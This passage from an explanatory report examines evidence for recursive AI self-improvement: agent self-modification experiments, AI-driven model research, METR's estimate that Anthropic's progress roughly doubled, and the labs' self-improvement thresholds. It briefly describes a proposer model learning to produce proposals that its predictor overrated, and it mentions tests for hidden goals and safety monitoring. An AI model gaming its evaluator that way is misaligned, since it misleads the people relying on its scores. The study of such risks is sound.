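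On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. A drop like this is common when researchers pick the best of many versions by their scores on a small test, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. The changes to the agent were sensible, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

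Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every change. Its gains came early and then quickly tapered off. This comparison is better evidence of a self-improvement loop than the rise to 50%, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

The procedure for choosing agents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent roughly as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best private ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further improvement, and they expect the underlying model to limit what the software around it can achieve.

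Later systems let the AI change more of its own machinery. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Eurisko broke whenever it tried something similar.

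Other experiments show gains levelling off. *Sports Agent* (2026) followed 30 successive versions of the software around an agent that answers questions about sports data. The score rose from 78.2 to a peak of 89.5 at version 19 and was 89.0 at the final version.

Many apparent improvements may also be luck. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) scored the same versions repeatedly to measure how much scores varied by chance. In three runs of one system, 33 of the 60 accepted changes moved the score by less than two standard deviations of this variation. Of the 31 clear gains in those runs, 29 started from versions that had not yet switched on semantic retrieval, which finds stored notes by their meaning. After that one large upgrade, there was little left to find. An agent working on a different kind of task did better, with 12 clear gains before the upgrade and 9 after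 it.

*Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) tested a self-improving system by removing one component at a time. Performance fell most when the system accepted changes without testing them, and faulty changes accumulated. Even then, the agent did better than an unchanged one.

### Improving a smaller model

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch goes further by letting an AI change how another model is trained. akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* explains that the user gives a language model an existing training project and tells it to keep tinkering. Karpathy used it on nanochat, a compact program for training a small language model. The AI reads the code, searches the web for ideas, edits the program and retrains the model, often overnight, until it stops finding improvements or runs out of time or money.

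akiranin tried Autoresearch on a program that measures a person's pulse with a phone camera. By morning it had beaten the result of months of work by hand. That is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the method is useful beyond language models. akiranin nevertheless doubts that it amounts to AI building its own successor, because the best available model is improving "a toy version of itself, at best". A benchmark called PostTrainBench has the same limitation. It gives an AI one graphics processor, a small model and 10 hours to raise that model's scores on other tests.

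In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues trained an AI specifically for this kind of research. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to propose changes to small language models, including nanochat models. A second AI turned each proposal into code. The system then trained the modified model from scratch and compared its prediction loss with that of the standard version.

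Real experiments were too expensive to provide all the feedback. Training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a single processor, and ordinary reinforcement learning would have needed 25,600 such runs, costing more than $16 million. Lin and colleagues instead had another language model predict each result from the records of real experiments. They periodically ran the proposals it rated highest and added the results to its records. When they left out these updates, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random, because the proposer had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated.

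They then tested the proposers with real training runs on tasks the proposers had not been trained on. The table gives the results for conventional language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four proposals | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 past experiments | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
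| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown 300 past experiments | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained by Lin and colleagues | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

The trained Qwen's average gain was more than two and a half times that of GPT-6-sol, a much more capable model overall. But Qwen did better in only 57% of direct comparisons, so much of its advantage must come from a minority of cases with large differences. Even so, a fairly small model with the right training can outdo a frontier model at one part of AI research. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a system can improve other systems.

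The untrained Qwen's average proposal did harm, but its best proposal out of four helped more than GPT-6-sol's best. A weak researcher can make progress if it can test several ideas with few resources and keep only the one that works.

### Improving the next frontier model

AI has already slightly sped up the training of its successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

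Given those two figures, the operation takes up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that. The 1% saving would shorten a three-month training run by about a day, and halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size. The time saved for Google's engineers may matter more, since AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing such an operation from weeks to days. People still chose the problems and decided what the tests should measure.

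A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system was now regularly used to design Google's AI chips and had doubled the training speed of one of the largest models at Klarna, a payments company. The update reported no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Experts had probably tuned Google's training code far more than Klarna's, which would leave less for AlphaEvolve to improve.

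The speed of a program is easy to measure, but developing a new model also requires people to choose research questions and interpret ambiguous results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system, The AI Scientist, on more of this work. The AI Scientist thinks of an idea, checks it against published research, writes and runs the experiments, and produces a complete paper. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

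One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Lu and colleagues then withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers by people would have been accepted. People also selected the most promising work at each stage, though they did not edit it. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what AI can do now.

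These experiments do not establish that an AI could build a better frontier model by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a model, which helps the model use the abilities it already has, but it never changed the model itself. Improving a small model is easier than improving a frontier model, partly because the AI can use published methods that worked in larger models, while a frontier laboratory needs methods that nobody has published.

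Tests at the frontier also take far more computation. By a standard rule of thumb, training one of Lin and colleagues' models with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about four million times as large. A laboratory cannot try four changes at that scale and keep the best, so it needs proposals that are good on average, and the untrained Qwen's were not. It can test ideas on small models first, but some that work there will not work on large ones.

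Most importantly, the small models that Lin and colleagues improved did no research, and The AI Scientist's papers did not improve The AI Scientist. Such experiments can show that AI is good at research, but not whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

### What a direct test of a threshold would look like

To look for a threshold, researchers could run the same loop with perhaps ten models of increasing ability, keeping everything else the same, including the starting software, computing budget, number of rounds and hidden final test. They would run each model several times to average out luck. For each model, they would also run the comparison that Zhang and colleagues used, in which the original version of the software writes every change. The difference between the two results is what self-improvement adds. If this difference grew steadily with model ability, there would be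 no sign of a threshold. If it stayed near zero up to a certain model and was large for every model above it, that would suggest a threshold.

The total gain could still be misleading, because a small difference between models can grow into a large one over many rounds, just as a small difference in passing on knowledge could have separated humans from chimpanzees. If the first round adds 5 points and each later round adds a fixed percentage of the previous round's gain, raising that percentage from 90% to 95% doubles the long-run total from 50 points to 100. Researchers should also report this percentage for each model. They need a measure that can keep improving for a long time, such as the amount of computation needed to train a model of a given quality, rather than a SWE-bench score.

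Several studies contain parts of such a test. Zhang and colleagues gave the software that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had developed to two other models:

| Model | SWE-bench score with the original software | With the improved software |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

The three models began within four points of one another, but the same improvements raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score four times as much as o3-mini's. This may be because a better model can use good tools more effectively, or because tools that one Claude model designed suit another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the improvements, so the table measures only how well each model used them.

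Two other comparisons varied the model that makes the improvements. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the original technical paper, notes that the system's results were worse when it used only small language models. In the study of memory systems, changes matched to particular failures repaired 26–31% of those failures in most runs, but only 11% when the weaker GPT-4o-mini diagnosed the problems. The model's ability clearly matters in both cases, but comparing only two levels of ability cannot show whether results improve steadily or jump at some point.

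Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a threshold could also depend on how many proposals a laboratory can test. If it could test only one, the untrained Qwen would usually make the laboratory's model worse and GPT-6-sol would on average make it better, which would look like a threshold between the two. If it could test four and keep the best, both would help and the apparent threshold would disappear.

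Lu and colleagues came closest to the full test when they ran The AI Scientist with about a dozen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had an AI reviewer score the papers. Scores rose with the models' release dates, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Each data point rests on only three or six papers, so a moderate jump in scores could easily go unnoticed. Release date is also only a rough measure of ability.

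The AI reviewer is another weakness. It predicted the conference's decisions about as accurately as human reviewers agreed with one another, but it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected in 2025, compared with 17% for the human reviewers in an earlier experiment. It may also have given newer models' papers higher scores for being more polished. To test self-improvement, Lu and colleagues would have to let each model use its own findings to improve The AI Scientist, then see whether the next papers were better.

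## What AI companies' own records show

The companies that train the largest models already use them to help build the next ones, at a scale no outside experiment can match. They also decide how much of this outsiders see. Pachocki's view that AI could soon help produce breakthroughs in training algorithms is a forecast, but Anthropic has published measurements of its own work. In 2026 it also let an outside group examine its internal data.

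### Who writes the code

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic counts the merged lines of code that it can trace to Claude. This count misses some of Claude's lines, and the untraced lines include files that other programs generated, so people probably typed well under 20% of the merged code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more for Claude's share, which includes scripts and experimental code.

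The choice of what to count has caused confusion before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, news articles reported that the forecast had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark elsewhere give the baseline as 2021–2025, which would make the increase larger, because output had already begun to climb in 2025. They say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

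Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned a person to the job.

### What employees and internal tests report

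In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

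Redwood Research explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic was equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers such a speed-up very unlikely. An engineer could honestly report four times the output on a coding project and still be far short of a fourfold speed-up across all their work.

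METR had already criticized another staff survey, which Anthropic used to argue that its February 2026 models carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR (2026) found the survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

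Anthropic's tests don't rely on people judging their own productivity. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic does not expect similar gains in real training.

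Claude has also done a research project with little human help. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

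Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic identified 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and prompted Claude models to suggest alternatives. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude's suggestions might help a researcher who is stuck, but letting Claude overrule the researcher at every step would probably make the research worse.

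### METR's estimate of the pace

None of these figures measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its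 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had invited METR to examine the acceleration. On September 12, while METR was doing this work, Amodei urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that promises to slow down needs a way to measure its pace, and Kaplan's December proposals include tracking how much AI speeds up AI research.

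METR published its findings on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how it reached them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

The main published measure was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

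The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The results for released models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

Other choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handled the data, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its best models. And "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

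After considering all the evidence, including what it could not publish, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to ability on less clearly defined work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

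METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Suppose Anthropic's old pace was 1, its present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, its pace would now be about 1.2. The company would be progressing twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate and Anthropic's public statement in August could both be right, because they make different comparisons.

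Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

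Bot Mutiny describes other limits on the assessment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between improving capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

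On the other hand, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

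### From lines of code to overall progress

The share of code that AI writes, how much faster staff work, and the pace of overall progress are different quantities. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a week, as before, and AI adds 400 lines of tests and minor tools. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer's original work goes no faster.

Even when AI speeds up the original work, much of the gain can be lost before the model is finished. The table shows a simplified example of a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and makes coding eight times as fast.

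| Activity | Assumption | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI writes most of it | 8 times |
| A researcher's whole job | Coding took half the time, and the other half is no faster | 1.78 times |
| Finding better training methods | Researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally | 1.33 times |
| Overall progress | Half came from better methods and half from more training computing, which grows as before | 1.17 times |

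Coding falls from 50% of the old working time to about 6%, while the other 50% remains, so the same work gets done about 1.78 times as fast. Experiments still need as many chips as before, so the laboratory finds better methods only √1.78, or 1.33, times as fast. Computing power for training grows at the same rate as before, which halves the remaining gain. Progress is 17% faster, even though AI writes most of the code.

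Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on its Anthropic assessment, makes a similar calculation in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If overall progress has doubled with no faster growth in computing, the search for better methods must have sped up by about 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Because experiments also need chips, Cotra then squares the range, which implies that staff are working at about four to nine times their old speed. Keeping up that pace as the easier discoveries run out would require a further increase, so Cotra suggests, with great uncertainty, that the current figure is perhaps ten times.

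In the simplified laboratory, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output, so faster coding can't explain a ninefold speed-up. That would require AI to take over nearly 90% of the work that used to fill researchers' time. Tadepalli's formula gives a higher limit because plentiful work can partly make up for scarce work. When AI can do half of the tasks, the multiple can reach 5.9, which is within Cotra's range. Either AI now helps with much more than coding, or it has sped up overall progress by less than METR thinks, or research depends less on experiments and computing than Cotra assumes.

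Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. These reports only weakly support that figure, because the company itself doubted its employees' estimate of a fourfold speed-up in March.

Human review is one of the limits that the table leaves out. It became a bottleneck at Anthropic as engineers produced more code, so an automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, leaving people or other checks to find the rest.

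### Programmers before truck drivers

In 2007, Hall thought the first human-level AIs would probably be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. AI has instead taken over parts of programming first, though it has not fully replaced people in any of these jobs. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Driverless taxis have had to stop using freeways, and chatbots still make mistakes that a careful secretary would catch.

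Hall's order was reasonable if jobs that need less education are easier for machines. But being able to test the work safely turned out to matter more. A computer can run code and test it, usually before a mistake does any harm, while a self-driving truck has to get each decision right on the road.

The mistake affects the distance between Hall's two thresholds. Hall expected a slow takeoff partly on the assumption that early AIs would do work that had little to do with AI research. But programming is a large part of AI research, so AI became useful to its own developers early on. The self-improvement loop began to help them before AI had the general ability of a research scientist.

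Hall expected AI to improve itself at the pace of the whole AI field only once it had the ability of about a thousand very bright people working together. If METR's guesses are right, AI has already raised Anthropic's pace of research by about 80%. Anthropic is not the whole field, but AI is contributing this much there while people still do or direct the parts of research that it cannot do alone. Staff can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, which lowers the level of ability it needs to speed up research.

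Hall's higher threshold may still exist. Anthropic's researchers still do work that Hall thought required research scientists, such as choosing important problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. A doubled pace would also count as runaway improvement only if it kept rising by itself.

### Company interest and the missing "self"

Anthropic stands to gain if people believe its models are improving quickly. Fortune (2026) notes that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June account while preparing to go public. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the figures. METR's later assessment came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut.

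In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) writes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry. Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

These interests are a good reason to want the redacted evidence, but not all of them encourage exaggeration. News that Claude helps build Claude may please investors, but it may also prompt regulators to intervene. In August, Anthropic chose the more cautious public description, "not yet by a factor of 2", when its private estimate was just below two.

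Salvaggio also doubts the common interpretation of the benchmark results. Developers train models with rewards for answers that a program can check, and the tests favor the same kind of question. Better scores therefore show that models have improved at checkable tasks such as coding, but not that they have gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but not the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest of the research. They did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach was plainly not working. Anthropic's agents had done far better on the weak-supervision problem, where people had supplied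 a score that showed whether each attempt was an improvement. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, so they are better evidence about research with a defined measure of success than about research without one.

Salvaggio then asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Claude helps Anthropic's employees build a different model rather than rewriting itself, and those employees choose the goals and judge the results. On this description, the company improves itself, with Claude as one part of it.

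This matters more for predictions that the acceleration will continue without people in charge. It doesn't undermine METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace while people still run it. Salvaggio expects that many copies of one model, working in a closed loop, would converge on the same ideas, much as a microphone placed near its own speaker produces a howl. This is only an analogy, but Hall relied on a similar point when he argued that a scientific community needs members with different biases.

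In response to doubts about Claude's judgment, Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, each person could direct far more work than before. But someone would still have to choose among the results, and Anthropic's employees already have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

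## How companies and researchers define the threshold

Whether a doubled pace of progress counts as the start of runaway improvement depends on where the threshold is set. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that sets thresholds and the precautions the company intends to take when its AI crosses them. Each company decides for itself whether its AI has crossed one.

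### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had gained "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" in 2024. The higher one, Critical, is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of it:

- an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists
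- a model that brings about a new generation of AI, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months

OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. It calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, one that would appear only after a long delay. After three months at the faster pace, its models would have advanced about three generations, or more than a year's progress at the 2024 rate.

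OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do about a model that crosses a threshold. Management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that crosses the High threshold requires stronger security. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

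EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the lower threshold, in November 2026 and put GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below that level. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for High self-improvement but no separate tests for Critical, although it lists Critical tests for biology and cybersecurity.

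Cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt, offers a precedent for what a Critical rating would mean in practice. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and described stronger safeguards for its release. In November, OpenAI launched both GPT-6.2 models with Critical cybersecurity ratings. The halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI has safeguards that it considers sufficient, which it can prepare before announcing the rating. Those safeguards may still require substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, whose current wording on self-improvement dates from April 2025.

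*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody outside OpenAI checks these ratings. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, it says, but none tested it for self-improvement. It also argues that "superhuman" is unclear when applied to a research scientist, since models already outperform people at parts of the job. A model that proves theorems no mathematician could but picks poor research questions might or might not qualify.

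### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has one threshold for automated AI research and two ways to cross it. The first is replacement, meaning Claude could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is acceleration. Overall AI capabilities must improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

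Anthropic has rewritten this definition repeatedly. In 2025 it set a threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, a new policy redefined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

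The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI makes research twice as productive, so the pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet its threshold, because the growing difficulty of finding ideas might keep cancelling out the help from AI. In the terms of the growth models, the loop exists but is too weak to cause an explosion. Anthropic wants its threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been hard to define in a workable way.

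In August Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company's policy requires a doubling relative to both the earlier pace and the pace without AI. METR's later estimates imply a pace about twice the earlier one but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI, so they do not by themselves show that the company has met the threshold. A slightly higher estimate of the pace or of AI's contribution to it would imply that it has, and both estimates are very uncertain.

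Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to log and analyze all critical work on AI development, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models for hidden goals and publish reports on the risks. If the public version of a risk report on a model that crosses the threshold leaves out important information, Anthropic must also let an outside reviewer read a nearly complete version.

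Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that not even a government-backed thief or the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet this standard alone. It promises to delay development if necessary when it clearly leads every competitor, or when all competitors with similarly capable models already have strong protections. Its original 2023 policy went further, committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

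The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they want to go ahead largely because other companies' AI is just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines separate capability levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development and the pace of AI progress has increased "substantially" from historical rates. The framework does not quantify "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

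"Any" could mean every such team or just one. The difference is large because a team that makes existing code run faster would be much easier to automate than one that looks for new training methods. Google DeepMind probably means every team, since it warns in the framework that a model at this level could let its owner quickly reach far more powerful AI.

Besides tests, the company can draw on its own experience of using a model to judge how close that model is to either level, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google at speeding up AI research. With biological weapons, by contrast, it has to allow for the possibility that someone else will work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. The framework does not record whether any model has reached either level. Google DeepMind publishes its test results in separate safety reports on its models.

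At both levels, Google DeepMind requires a documented argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal review body has to approve the argument before Google releases the model or uses it internally in risky ways, including to automate AI research. The company can keep developing the model without that approval if it considers the model secure enough against theft. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, finds the governance section thin and the policy too dependent on internal judgment.

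| Threshold | What it measures | How much is enough | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | A good engineer for each one | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability or speed | Better than human scientists, or five times the 2024 speed for several months | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic | Staff replaced or rate of progress | All research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace | More monitoring and security, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
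| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of progress | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Safety argument before release or risky internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Staff replaced | Any AI research team, at about the same cost | The same, with the strictest security |

All of these thresholds concern AI's effect on research or its ability to do research, unlike Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss. None of these thresholds requires human-level general ability, since a system could reach all of them and still be unable to do an accountant's job.

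### A system that doubles research but replaces nobody

An AI could make a laboratory's research go twice as fast by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. If it couldn't choose a promising question or recognize a dead end, it still couldn't take over any researcher's whole job.

An example in Anthropic's policy helps to classify this system. In a normal year, a company uses three times as much computing for training than the year before and finds methods that make training three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing. Twice the normal rate of progress would mean two such increases in one year, or an 81-fold increase.

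The hypothetical AI doubles the pace of research, so methods improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Computing still grows threefold, so the total improvement is 27-fold. The company used to need a year and a half to achieve this, so progress is 50% faster, which falls short of Anthropic's threshold of 81-fold. To reach that threshold without extra computing, the AI would have to triple the pace of research.

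The same AI would probably reach OpenAI's High level, since doubling everyone's output is at least as much help as an engineer could give most researchers. It would be far from Critical. It would not reach Google DeepMind's automation level, but it would reach the acceleration level if 50% counts as substantial. It could also cross Anthropic's threshold without replacing any employees, if AI made both chips and methods improve faster and overall progress doubled.

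An AI that could do everything a company's researchers do, no better and no faster, at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost. Such a system comes closest to the usual idea of a human-level AI researcher, but it would not reach Google DeepMind's automation level, because four times the cost is not "approximately comparable". It would not clearly count as Critical at OpenAI either, because it is not superhuman and would be too expensive to speed anything up by much.

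To compare the three companies on "the self-improvement threshold," a regulator would need to know how much faster progress has become, how much of that is due to AI, which jobs AI can do from start to finish, and at what cost. Asking each company whether it had crossed the threshold would not give comparable answers.

### Routine development or self-improvement?

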